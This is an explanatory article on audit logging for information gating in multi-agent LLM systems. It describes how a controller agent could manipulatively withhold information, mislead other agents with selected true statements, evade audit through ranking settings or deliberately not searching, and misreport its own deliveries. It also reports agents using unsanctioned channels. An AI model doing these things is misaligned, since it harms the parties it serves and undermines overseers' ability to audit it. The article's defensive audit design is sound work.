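# What logs must record to audit information gating in multi-agent systems

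## Information gating and what an audit of it tries to find out

Information gating is the choice of which information to pass to which agent, in what form and when, in a multi-agent system. The controller is the component that makes this choice. It can be a planning agent that hands out subtasks, a manager agent that decides who may observe whom, or the agent of a company that runs a market where other companies' agents trade. Every controller leaves some information out. It may do so because the agents work better without it, or because the controller's operator profits when some agent doesn't have it. The messages can look identical in both cases, so an audit uses records of what the controller had, what it passed on and what followed to work out why information was left out.

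### Agents, harnesses and orchestrators

Most of these agents run on large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce text. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a model alone "answers one prompt and stops". An agent is a model run in a loop. It plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web search or a database query, reads the result and plans again. The harness is the software that keeps the loop going. It calls the model, carries out the tool calls, passes messages along and decides when to stop. Some engineers use "harness" only for the loop itself and call the instructions and tool descriptions around it the scaffold. The broader sense, which covers both, is more useful to an auditor because the same software usually writes the log.

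A model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at one step, including instructions, the conversation so far, tool results, and retrieved documents. It retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to put an earlier fact back into the window before the model can use it. Whoever decides what enters an agent's window therefore controls most of the information the agent has about its task, apart from what it can look up itself.

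Centralised designs are among the most widely used multi-agent systems, according to *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in them. An orchestrator divides the user's request into subtasks, assigns each to a subagent, tracks progress and decides whether to continue, change course or stop. It sees the whole task, while each subagent works on a part. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator never acts on the outside world. It has two tools, one to delegate and one to finish, and it creates each subagent by specifying instructions, context, tools and a model. Apart from giving the final answer, it affects the result only through those specifications.

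An orchestrator may pass very little information to a subagent. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context window and receives only a prompt from the parent agent. If the parent leaves a file path or an earlier decision out of that prompt, the subagent has to find it with its own tools or do without it. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that copies the whole conversation. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the orchestrator and the subagents all write to a shared memory, only the orchestrator reads it, and the subagents cannot message one another.

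Some systems hardly gate information. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted firms for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and found that few yet connect agents by design, with coding tools the main exception. A router agent that hands a customer's query to a specialist agent typically passes on all of the original context. But agents that answer to different people already deal with one another. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) begins with a case in which about seventy people authorized Claude agents to bargain for them.

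### Why a controller passes on less than it has

Every agent that receives a text has to process it, which costs money and takes time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while agents in general use about 4 times as many. Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, says they use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, partly because several agents hold copies of the same context. If a controller forwards 100,000 tokens to each of ten subagents, the system has a million tokens to process before any subagent begins work. Two of the built-in subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, start without the project's instruction files "to keep research fast and inexpensive".

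Apart from its cost, a longer context makes models recall its contents less accurately, an effect that engineers call context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes this partly to the architecture of LLMs, which relates every token to every other. A context of *n* tokens contains *n*² such pairs, so doubling its length quadruples the number of relations that the model has to handle. The article advises giving the model the smallest set of tokens that contains the information it needs. In an example from Anthropic's guide to multi-agent systems, a customer support agent has to diagnose a technical fault and needs a few facts about the order. A separate lookup agent reads the order history, which runs to more than 2,000 tokens, and passes on only the 50 to 100 that matter. The support agent works better without the rest, which is at least 95% of the text.

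Privacy and security are also reasons to restrict what agents share. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of risks in multi-agent systems, notes that agents often handle personal or proprietary data and share it through messages and common memory, so a supply-chain system could leak sensitive data while coordinating its purchasing and logistics agents. The review also describes "prompt infection", in which a malicious instruction hidden in a text spreads from agent to agent like a computer virus. A controller that screens what passes between agents can stop the spread. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) argues for dividing information among agents because an agent that combines information, authority and the power to act brings privacy exposure and weak oversight. That argument applies with some force to the controller too, because information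 collects there.

### Cooperative and manipulative restriction

Restriction is *cooperative* when it serves the agents the controller withholds information from, or the task they share. It is *manipulative* when it serves the controller or its operator and harms those agents' interests. An agent's interests here are those of the person or company it works for, which avoids the question of whether software has a welfare of its own. Restriction can benefit the operator without being manipulative. For example, a market operator saves money by sending each bidder only the documents on that bidder's goods, and the bidders may lose nothing.

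This definition leaves out intent, which many accounts of manipulation include. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus definition and sorted the existing ones by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. On its account, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Several proposed tests for intent require the system's world model and utility function, which an LLM does not readily expose and a message log does not contain. Covertness is easier to observe but does little to distinguish manipulation from legitimate summarising, because a subagent that receives a one-page summary cannot tell what it omits, even when the omission is justified.

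The remaining criteria, incentive and harm, determine whose interests a restriction serves. Incentive concerns whether the controller or its operator stood to gain, and harm concerns whether the agents were worse off than they would have been with the missing item. Harm is difficult to judge because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues, who study the influence of AI on people, show how much the result depends on the choice of baseline. They also count some influence as manipulation even when it does no clear harm, such as a default setting that nudges people to register as organ donors. The definition used for gating is narrower and excludes such cases.

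Agents can know different things without anything being wrong. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that unequal information causes no trouble while agents report truthfully and their incentives agree, but becomes a problem when their goals diverge. They mostly discuss subagents that know more than their supervisor. In gating, the controller knows more, but the same condition applies. If one company runs the controller and all the subagents for a single task, the controller ordinarily has little to gain from keeping them ignorant, unless it has acquired a goal of its own. Rauba and colleagues take that possibility seriously because of experiments in simulated settings. When several companies' agents share a system, conflicting incentives are built in. Even then, a controller may have good reason to show agents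 different things. In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), cooperation and total payoffs rose when a trained governor chose what history each agent saw. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, report a game in which the group did best when its members had no information about one another's moves.

Checking that every message was true is not enough either. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) studies a game in which player A always picks the move whose worst outcome is best, while player B may truthfully disclose some of its own future moves. Suppose, as an invented example, that A receives 0 or 2 for going left and 1 or 3 for going right, depending on B's reply. Without further information, A goes right, where the worst result is 1. If B truthfully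 discloses that it would answer left with the move that gives A 2, A switches to left, because a certain 2 beats a guaranteed minimum of 1. B has not disclosed that it would have answered right with the move that gives A 3.

Artemov and Prud'homme prove that when each player has *n* moves with two options at each, B needs at most *n* disclosures to bring about any outcome that disclosure can induce. With ten moves each, the game has 2²⁰ possible endings, about a million, but B needs at most ten true statements. In the proof, B discloses its own plans rather than documents, and a real bidding agent might not follow A's cautious rule. The proof shows that one party can steer another with a few selected true statements, but finding out how often controllers do this requires empirical evidence.

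### Notation

Let *t* be a moment at which the controller decides what to pass on.

- A(t) is the set of items that the controller had at time *t*.
- D(i,t) is the set of items that agent *i* had received by time *t*, through every channel.
- W(i,t) = A(t) − D(i,t) is the withheld set: the items in A(t) that are missing from D(i,t).

If the controller holds a price history, a delivery schedule and a defect report, and Agent 2 has received the first two, then W(2,t) contains only the defect report. Because the withheld set depends on t, a report that arrives an hour after bidding closes is still in the set when the agent bids, even though the agent eventually receives it.

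The size of W(i,t) means little, because for a subagent with a small, well-defined job it may contain nearly everything the controller has. The set also misses falsehoods, since a claim that the controller invented appears in D(i,t) but was never in A(t). Summaries are also hard to represent in this notation, because a summary may deliver a report's conclusion but omit a figure that the agent needed. An auditor can deal with this by treating each claim, rather than each document, as an item, but this takes more work and some judgement about where one claim ends.

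### A constructed example: 200 tenders

This example and its figures are invented. A controller runs 200 tenders. Three agents compete in each tender, and each offers the buyer its own lot (a batch of goods). Agent 1 belongs to the company that operates the controller, while agents 2 and 3 belong to other companies. For each tender, the controller holds one defect report describing a fault that affects some agents' lots but not others. An agent that does not know about a fault in its own lot is likely to misprice its bid.

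| Agent | Belongs to the controller's operator | Report affects the agent's lot | Tenders | Report delivered | Report withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 180 | 171 | 9 |
| 1 | Yes | No | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| 2 | No | No | 120 | 24 | 96 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| 3 | No | No | 120 | 24 | 96 |

In 32 tenders, the report affected Agent 3's lot and did not reach Agent 3. In any one of them, the controller may have withheld the report so that Agent 3 would misprice its bid and Agent 1 would win. It may also have misread the report and concluded that the lot was sound, followed a confidentiality term that barred Agent 3's company from seeing the document, or just written a poor message. Controllers write poor messages without any motive. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research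 the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Each of these explanations would leave the same record, a defect report in W(3,t). The controller also left the report out nine times when it affected Agent 1's lot, and an aim of favouring Agent 1 can hardly explain those omissions.

To get further than the single item, an auditor asks five questions.

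| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What did the controller have when it decided? | Availability record: A(t) for each decision |
| What reached each agent, and when? | Delivery record: D(i,t), through every channel |
| Which items did the rules require, allow or forbid the controller to pass on? | Disclosure rule, with its version and the date on which the operator fixed it |
| Did agents in the same relevant position receive the same items? | Delivery records of all the agents, with each agent's position (in the tenders, whether the report affected its lot) |
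| Did restriction go together with gains for the controller or its operator? | Outcome record for the controller, its operator and each agent |

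## What information the controller had available

A message log shows only what the controller sent, so an auditor who has only the messages cannot tell whether the controller withheld an item or never had it. For example, suppose the controller sent Agent 3 a price history and a delivery schedule in one of the 32 tenders in which a defect report affected Agent 3's lot but did not reach Agent 3. If the inspector had filed the report a day late, the controller would have had no report to withhold, and the log would contain the same two documents.

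### Why the messages cannot settle it

Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this point in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when a claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. If two possible histories leave identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, the rule must return the same verdict for both because it depends only on the records. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

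Zhao illustrates the proof with an agent that sends an email and leaves it out of its own log. The two histories differ at a mail gateway run by another team, because the unlogged email still passed through it. Withholding is harder to catch because the defect report passed through no gateway in either history, so even a perfect record of every delivery would be the same in both. Only a record of what the controller received, the availability record A(t), can distinguish them.

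If the availability record omits a document from A(t), that document is also missing from the withheld set, and the controller appears to have withheld less than it did. Omitting a document from the record of D(i,t) makes it appear to have withheld more. An incomplete or missing availability record therefore benefits the operator, whether the gap is deliberate or accidental.

To show that the controller withheld a particular report, an auditor needs one authentic entry in A(t) and a delivery record complete enough to prove that the report never arrived. The auditor needs all of A(t) to show that the controller withheld nothing important.

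### Three meanings of "available"

The contents of A(t) depend on how the harness, the software around a model, feeds it information. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a family of open-source agents that run on a user's own machine. When a message arrives, the harness fetches part of the stored session history and part of the long-term memory. It combines them with descriptions of the agent's identity, tools and skills, and adds the message. The model reads the resulting list, and the harness appends each tool result to it during the run.

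People use "available" to describe a document in any of three situations. The document may be in the list that the model reads. It may be in memory, session history or a tool's output but not yet in that list. Or the model may be able to get it by calling a tool that it hasn't yet called.

A(t) includes any text that was in the controller's context when it chose what to pass on, even if the model may have overlooked it. Suppose the defect report is on page 60 of a very long context and nothing in the controller's output suggests that the model used it. Models recall long contexts less accurately, so the model may have missed the report, but it still belongs in A(t). Whether the model overlooked the report bears on why the model withheld it, and an auditor shouldn't have to answer that before filling in the record.

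A(t) should include information the controller held but did not show to the model. Suppose the controller searches a document store, the search returns 50 documents, and the harness puts the top ten into the context. The defect report ranks eleventh, and the model passes on everything it has seen about Agent 3's lot. The report was still available to the controller, because the ranking function helps decide what the agents receive and is therefore part of the controller. If A(t) covered only the context, the controller would have withheld nothing, and an operator could withhold information through the ranking function without any risk of discovery. The record should also show that the model never saw the report, so that the auditor knows to check the search settings and who chose them.

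"Available" can mean information the controller could have reached but never requested. Taken literally, this meaning is too broad to be useful for an inventory, because a controller with a web search tool can reach much of the public web. But if such information is left out altogether, the easiest way for a controller to evade the audit is to avoid looking. In a variant of the tender example, the defect reports are in an inspection database. The controller queries the database for Agent 1's lots but never for Agent 3's, so it never holds a report on Agent 3's lot. The withheld set W(3,t) therefore contains no such report, and the controller has obeyed any rule requiring it to pass on the defect reports it holds, but Agent 3 still misprices its bids.

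In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court described a wilfully blind person as one who believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Logs don't record beliefs, but they can record pointers to information, such as a file name in a directory listing, the subject line of an email, or a notice that the database has one new entry for lot 3. If the controller's context contained such a pointer, and the controller opened the matching files for other lots but not for this one, the operator needs to explain why.

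If there was no pointer, the auditor can only examine the pattern of queries. An uneven pattern may be innocent, because queries take time and money and a competent controller searches where it expects to find something. The operator can remove most of this doubt by fixing a search duty in advance, such as "query the inspection database for every lot before bidding opens". If the controller must also log each query and its result, including empty results, a missing query is a breach regardless of what it would have returned. The duty must name particular sources, because no controller can search everywhere.

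For an audit of gating, A(t) is best defined as everything in the context and everything held outside it, with each item labeled accordingly. A(t) excludes information that the controller could reach but never requested. To account for that information, the auditor needs a list of the tools and data sources the controller had permission to use and a log of the queries it made. The list alone is not enough because, as Zhao points out, a configuration can show only what an agent could do, and establishing what it did requires a record of the run.

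### Capturing A(t)

The harness, or other software alongside it, has to take a snapshot at each gating decision. Sending a message or creating a subagent can trigger the snapshot, but when the controller sends nothing to Agent 3, there is no event to trigger one. The system therefore also needs snapshots at fixed moments when the agents have to act, such as the close of bidding.

The snapshot starts with an exact copy of the list the model read, in the same order. Rebuilding that list later from its sources is unreliable because the harness selects and shortens material as it assembles the list, and a software update can change how it does so.

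The snapshot must also include tool and retrieval results as they arrived. If a database returns 400 rows and the harness cuts them to 50, the snapshot must include all 400, or at least a reference to a stored copy. For a search, it must include the query, the full ranked list of hits, and a mark on those that entered the context, so that auditors can see which hits were left out.

The log needs to record the version number of the controller's memory as well as a copy of it. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep long-term lessons and daily notes in separate text files, which change from one session to the next. A copy made a week after the tender may include things the controller learned later and lack things it has since overwritten.

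The snapshot should also include messages from other agents, even unread ones in a queue. If subagents write to a shared memory that only the orchestrator reads, all of that memory is part of A(t).

For each item, the log must then record when it reached the system and when it entered the model's context. Suppose the log shows the defect report arriving at 10:00:03 and the controller messaging Agent 3 at 10:00:05. If the clocks behind those entries can differ by five seconds, the auditor can't tell which came first. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard for logging in AI systems, requires timestamps as accurate as the type of event demands and recommends that log entries follow the order of events where feasible. Within one system, a single counter that numbers every arrival and dispatch records their order without relying on clocks.

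Compaction makes it hardest to determine what information the controller had. When a context approaches its limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, usually written by a model. Suppose a 180,000-token context includes the defect report, but the 6,000-token summary says only "inspection documents received for all lots". An hour later the controller briefs Agent 3, and a snapshot of the context at that moment shows no defect report. If the old session history still exists, the controller holds the report but doesn't show it to the model. If the harness has deleted the history, the controller no longer has the report, and the decision about what to put in the summary kept it from Agent 3. The system should therefore treat each compaction as a gating decision and keep the text before it, the text after it and a link between them.

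Current agents fall well short of recording what information the controller had available. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and rated system logging as absent in three and partial in the fourth. An availability record consists largely of session history, tool outputs and log files. Pirch and colleagues class these as temporary state, which an agent can delete at the end of its loop because it doesn't need them for its basic operation.

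Zhao works through a case in which a storage migration destroys an hour of a server's log, and concludes that the auditor should return "undecidable" for the affected email and report the lost log as a separate fault. The auditor should treat a gap in A(t) the same way. If a snapshot is lost, the auditor shouldn't infer that the controller had nothing, or that the snapshot contained the defect report.

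### What no snapshot contains

A model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, hold a great deal of knowledge from training. For example, the controller's weights may encode that a certain brand of pump has a history of cracked seals, although no document in its context mentions it. Nobody can list everything the weights encode. An auditor can ask a stored copy of the same model about the seals, but a correct answer shows only that the model can produce the fact when asked, not that the fact played any part in the tender. An operator could also evade the audit by training the controller's model further on private inspection reports, which would then influence the controller's choices without appearing in any inventory. Logs can close part of this gap by recording which model version ran and what data the operator used to train it further.

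A(t) also omits inferences that the model did not write down. For example, a shipping note may record that lot 3 travelled in container 88, and a separate notice may record that container 88 got wet. Both facts are in A(t), but the conclusion that lot 3 has water damage is not. An auditor who combines the two records in hindsight may blame the controller as if it had made the connection.

A(t) also does not cover what the operator's staff know. An employee who hears about the fault by telephone can instruct the controller to leave inspection documents out of all briefings this week. The snapshot would contain the instruction but not the employee's reason for it.

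### What a full inventory costs

Context snapshots take little storage. A context of 100,000 tokens is about 0.4 megabytes of English text. Ten snapshots for each of the 200 tenders make 2,000 snapshots, or about 0.8 gigabytes, even if the system saves repeated passages every time.

The main drawback of the inventory is that it puts everyone's sensitive data in one place. The tender controller holds the draft bids of three companies, along with confidential terms and perhaps the names of staff. A thief who copies the availability record gets all of this data, and so does an auditor who works for one of the bidders. Separating the data by owner afterwards is difficult. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation between tools in the agents they studied, so the output of one tool ends up in the same context as the output of the next. A complete inventory can therefore defeat one of the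 good reasons for gating information, which is to keep each party's data confidential.

An index reduces the exposure because the items stay under their existing controls and the auditor receives only a list with one line per item. Each line contains a content hash and a reason code. The hash is a short string computed from the item, and in practice it changes if anyone alters the item. The controller picks the reason code from a fixed list when it decides not to pass the item on.

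| Item | Hash begins | Kind | Source | Arrived | In the model's context | Sent to Agent 3 | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | c07a | Price history | Market database | 09:12 | Yes | Yes | |
| 418 | 5e19 | Delivery schedule | Buyer | 09:15 | Yes | Yes | |
| 419 | b83d | Defect report | Inspector | 09:31 | Yes | No | Not relevant to recipient |
| 420 | 26f4 | Draft bid | Agent 2 | 09:40 | Yes | No | Confidential, term 7 |
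| 421 | d9c2 | Inspection photographs | Inspector | 09:31 | No | No | None given |

The auditor can check item 420 without reading Agent 2's bid by looking up whether term 7 covers draft bids. For item 419, the auditor asks for the report, confirms that its hash matches the logged one, and finds that the report names Agent 3's lot, so the reason code was wrong. The controller may have misread the report or favoured Agent 1, but the operator cannot now cite confidentiality, because the controller gave a different reason at the time. For item 421, the auditor has to ask about the search settings.

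A hash does not conceal an item that has few possible values. If the item is a price between 1 and 100,000, anyone who holds the index can hash all 100,000 possibilities in moments and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to each item before hashing prevents this, provided the operator keeps the value for the auditor. The auditor also cannot tell from a hash whether the description beside it is accurate, and if the operator destroys the item, the auditor learns only that something existed. Reason codes can be unreliable too, because a language model's stated reason for a choice is more generated text and may not reflect what determined the choice. The codes are useful mainly because they commit the controller to a claim that someone can check.

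### The privilege log as a precedent

US courts have long required something very similar. In civil litigation, each side must hand over relevant documents the other requests, but may withhold privileged ones, such as letters to its lawyers. Rule 26(b)(5)(A) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party that withholds privileged material to claim the privilege expressly and to describe the material well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the protected content. Lawyers usually comply with a privilege log, a table that gives each document's date, author, recipients, general subject and the privilege claimed. If the other side disputes an entry, the judge can read the document in private, and an auditor of information gating would have the same role.

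Under the rule, according to the advisory committee's 1993 note, a party that withholds documents without notice risks sanctions and may lose the privilege. An audit could likewise count an unlisted item as a breach, even if the controller had a good reason to withhold it. The note also accepts that itemised detail suits a few documents but may be unduly burdensome for a great many, particularly when they can be described by category. A controller needs the same allowance because an ordinary subagent receives almost none of the information the controller has. An entry such as "All 340 documents on other lots, not relevant to recipient" is reasonable as long as the auditor can open a sample of the 340.

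The burden of privilege logs is still disputed in the courts. Amendments to Rules 16(b) and 26(f) that took effect on 1 December 2025 have the parties discuss early in a case when and how they will comply with Rule 26(b)(5)(A), whose text did not change. Operators and auditors would likewise benefit from agreeing on the categories before the run.

The analogy has limits. A privilege log goes to the opposing side, but an index of tender documents has to stay with the auditor, because any bidder who saw the line "defect report, lot 3" would learn that the lot has a defect report. The court rule also covers only documents that the party would otherwise have to hand over, so it presupposes a standard of relevance. An audit of gating has to get that standard from its disclosure rules. Finally, a lawyer who signs discovery responses under Rule 26(g) certifies a reasonable inquiry and risks sanctions.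 A controller can't be sanctioned, so a person at the operator would have to sign for the index.

### Article 12 and ISO/IEC 24970

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these are events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. AAI Institute's *Record keeping* points out that Article 12 doesn't specify what data to record. Zhao adds that it doesn't identify which records would settle a claim about an agent or who should write them.

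artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, whose records include the time of use, the database searched, the data that matched and the people who verified the result. The database entry is the closest thing in Article 12 to an availability record, since it identifies what the system could search. There is no equivalent for a controller that briefs other agents.

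These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk obligations from 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A controller that runs tenders between companies doesn't obviously fall into either group. Where the Act does apply, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Six months may be too short if the pattern emerges only over 200 tenders.

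ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard whose 2025 draft contains the rules on timestamps, is meant to fill in some of the detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. According to Zhao, its latest step was on 28 August 2026, when it reached stage 50.20, ISO's code for a final draft going to ballot. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval at the end of September. Smith explains that the European standards link the international work to the Act and give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity.

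The 2025 draft would allow an operator to log most of A(t). Logs can include inputs and snapshots of a system's status, and the information to log can come from messages between the system and its components or from acquiring and using stored or external data. The draft permits this logging but does not require it; the operator must choose the relevant events according to risk. The triggers named in the draft's headings include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes, and the detection of unwanted bias, but none of them is a decision to withhold information.

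Neither text expressly covers information that a controller held and did not pass on. However, the ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events to log. If the operator listed unfair gating among its risks, an auditor can therefore ask why the log has no record of what information the controller had available. Otherwise, a log without that record may comply with the standard.

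## What each agent was actually given

An auditor finds the withheld set W(i,t) by taking everything in the availability record and removing whatever had reached agent *i* by time *t*. The delivery record shows what to remove, because it contains the exact input the agent's model received at each step, through any channel, and the time each item first appeared. Many systems log only outgoing messages. Such a log may include text that the recipient's model never read, and it omits anything the recipient received through other channels.

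### Received, sent and reachable

The controller's own account of a delivery is weak evidence. Suppose the controller in the tender example writes "briefed Agent 3 on inspection findings" in its notes, but the message to Agent 3 reads "inspection documents for lot 3 are complete". The note is generated text, and it describes a briefing that didn't happen. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) has the harness write the record whenever content passes between parts of the system, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. When an agent delegates a task, the record includes the task, the origin and sensitivity of the material sent with it, the subagent's permissions, and the result. In the paper's implementation, each delegation record took about 15 microseconds to write and 530 bytes to store, with the full text kept in a separate store.

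Even an exact copy of the outgoing message can overstate what the agent received. If the controller sends 12,000 tokens, the receiving harness keeps only the first 8,000, and the defect report begins at token 9,500, the report never reached Agent 3's model. Agent 3 belongs to another company and probably runs on that company's harness, in which case the controller withheld nothing. To establish who cut the text, the auditor needs it both as it left the controller and as it entered the model's context. Only Agent 3's company can supply the second version, and it may hesitate because the same context contains its bidding strategy. It could hand over just the passages that came from the controller. Such independent copies also help show whether the controller's log was falsified.

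A document that Agent 3 could have opened but didn't does not count as delivered. Otherwise, a controller could put the defect report in a folder of 4,000 files and claim to have disclosed it. The controller's availability record follows the same rule and leaves out information the controller could reach but never requested. The log should still list what each agent had permission to open and any pointers it received. If Agent 3's briefing included an instruction to read a named file before bidding, and the file was accessible, Agent 3's company has little basis for complaining that the controller hid it.

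An agent can also lose information it has received. According to OpenAI's documentation, its multi-agent service compacts the context of the main agent and of each subagent separately. A subagent that read a report at ten o'clock may be working at noon from a summary that omits the report. D(i,t) still includes the report because the agent received it, but the record should show when the report left the agent's context. Otherwise an auditor may conclude that the agent ignored information it no longer had.

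### Channels

| Channel | What counts as a delivery | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | Text that opens the agent's context | Full text, including any history copied from the controller |
| Follow-up messages | Text that arrives while the agent works | Text, time of sending, and the step at which the model first read it |
| Shared memory | Entries that the agent read | Entry, version and time of reading |
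| Files | Passages that the agent opened | Content hash and the pages or lines read |
| Tools | Tool descriptions and results | Permissions at each step, and every call with its result |
| Unsanctioned channels | Text in the model's input that no other channel explains | The model's full input at every step |

A task prompt may contain more than the message the controller wrote. In OpenAI's service, a parameter sets how much of the main agent's context goes to a new subagent, so a one-line task can come with a long conversation attached. OpenAI also adds its own instructions, which developers cannot edit or remove, to every agent's context. They are the same for all subagents and explain how the team works, so they matter little to an audit of gating, but a record of the exact input has to include them.

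For each follow-up message, the log needs to record when the controller sent it and when the agent read it. One action in OpenAI's service queues a message for an agent without starting a new turn, so the agent may read it well after the controller sent it. If the controller queues the defect report at 11:50 and Agent 3 submits its bid at 11:55 without starting another step, the report could not have affected the bid.

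Permissions can withhold information from an agent without any message being sent. In OpenAI's service, all agents have the same tools. Where a controller assigns tools to each agent separately, as the orchestrator in *AOrchestra* does, it can withhold every report in the inspection database from one agent by removing that agent's access. The log should also link each tool result to the call that produced it. Shah and Kathrotia describe a replay study in which one planted line of text usually defeated a check that relied on source information in the tool output itself. Linking results to calls fixed this weakness.

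Agents may also use channels that nobody approved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in July, during a cyber evaluation in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. If agents exchange information this way, an item the controller withheld may still have reached its target, and a delivery record built only from the approved channels would include too many items in the withheld set.

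Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that unlogged side channels remain an open problem in their design. Recording each model's full input reduces the problem, because a model can only use a text that is in its context. If an agent fetched a post from a message board, the post would appear in the recorded input as a tool result, even if nobody had thought to log the board. The method fails if an agent runs outside the harness that does the recording, and an auditor may not recognise a coded message.

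### Partial delivery

Suppose the defect report on lot 3 makes three claims: 16 of the lot's 200 pumps have cracked housings, repairs will cost about €18,000, and the cracked pumps are unsafe above 60% load. If Agent 3 receives only the summary "16 pumps have cracked housings", it gets the first claim but not the two it most needs to set a price. A claim-by-claim record would show one item delivered and two withheld.

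A paraphrase may cover every topic in the original but lose important details. "Some units show wear and may need attention" alludes to the cracks and the repairs, but a bidder would not infer a cost of €18,000 from it.

The controller can also make the report less useful while passing on all of it. It can send the report after Agent 3 has worked out its bid, so the auditor should compare the delivery time with the time of the agent's decision, not the close of bidding. It can send a price history of pumps in good condition first and the report several steps later, when the agent has already settled on an estimate. Or it can bury the report in a 300-page bundle. The record therefore needs the position of each item and the total length of the input. The auditor will have to judge burying by what the rules required and by how other agents received the same report, because no particular page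 number separates disclosure from concealment.

Much partial delivery is unintentional. In *The Hidden Killer in Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao describes asking an agent to turn a technical article into a short guide. The main agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, read the article and wrote its own instructions for a writing subagent. It asked for seven steps where Liao wanted four, and it left out the most important detail, the web address where readers could get their credentials. The subagent received only these instructions and produced a polished document without the address. This is one user's anecdote, and it isn't enough to support Liao's claim that a better model would not have helped.

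The losses compound when a message passes through several agents. In Liao's hypothetical calculation, if each of four layers drops 20% of the details, 0.8⁴ or about 41% remain. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of a related loss on the ConPACT suite, in which compaction kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. Extracting the constraints separately and pinning them in the context preserved most of them. Liao similarly recommends that the main agent pass on source material in full or as a file, and quote the user's request in a separate field. This also makes an audit easier, because an unaltered source is simple to match.

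### What agents tell each other

Few large studies have examined the content of messages between agents. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (Chun and Ahmed, 2026) tested five multi-agent designs, each with three agents, on 4,133 problems in mathematics, question answering and code, using two models per design, which produced 41,330 traces. Chun and Ahmed read a sample of 400 and derived five categories: answers, reasoning, verification, references to another agent's work, and statements that an answer is unchanged. A model then labelled all the traces. Most messages contained an answer and some reasoning. Verification was much less common, appearing in about 30% to 44% of responses in debates and in fewer than 10% where agents only revised their answers after seeing each other's.

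Chun and Ahmed also deleted one category at a time from the messages before the other agents saw them. Removing reasoning or verification significantly lowered performance, and restoring the critical categories recovered up to 86.2% of the failed cases. This suggests that partial delivery can leave an agent worse off if it omits the grounds for a conclusion, even an accurate one. The agents in these tests shared one goal and had no tools, and no controller chose what to pass on, so the study provides little evidence about how often agents in a market leave out reasons, or why.

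### Matching items to deliveries

The auditor must then compare both records to determine which available items appear in which inputs. Comparing content hashes is enough for an unaltered document. However, one extra space or a conversion from PDF to plain text changes the hash, so exact matching misses many documents that agents did receive. Standardising the spacing and hashing each paragraph separately helps with excerpts, but not with rewritten text. Exact matching can also overstate what an agent received if someone hashes the file before the harness shortens it.

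A looser test measures text overlap. The auditor counts how many of the item's words, or runs of several words, also occur in the agent's input, and treats anything above a threshold as delivered. A good paraphrase has little overlap and falls below the threshold, while two inspection reports written on the same template may share most of their text even though they concern different lots. A small edit can also reverse the meaning and barely change the overlap. Deleting "no" from "The inspector found no crack in the housing of lot 3" leaves ten of the eleven words, or 91%, in place.

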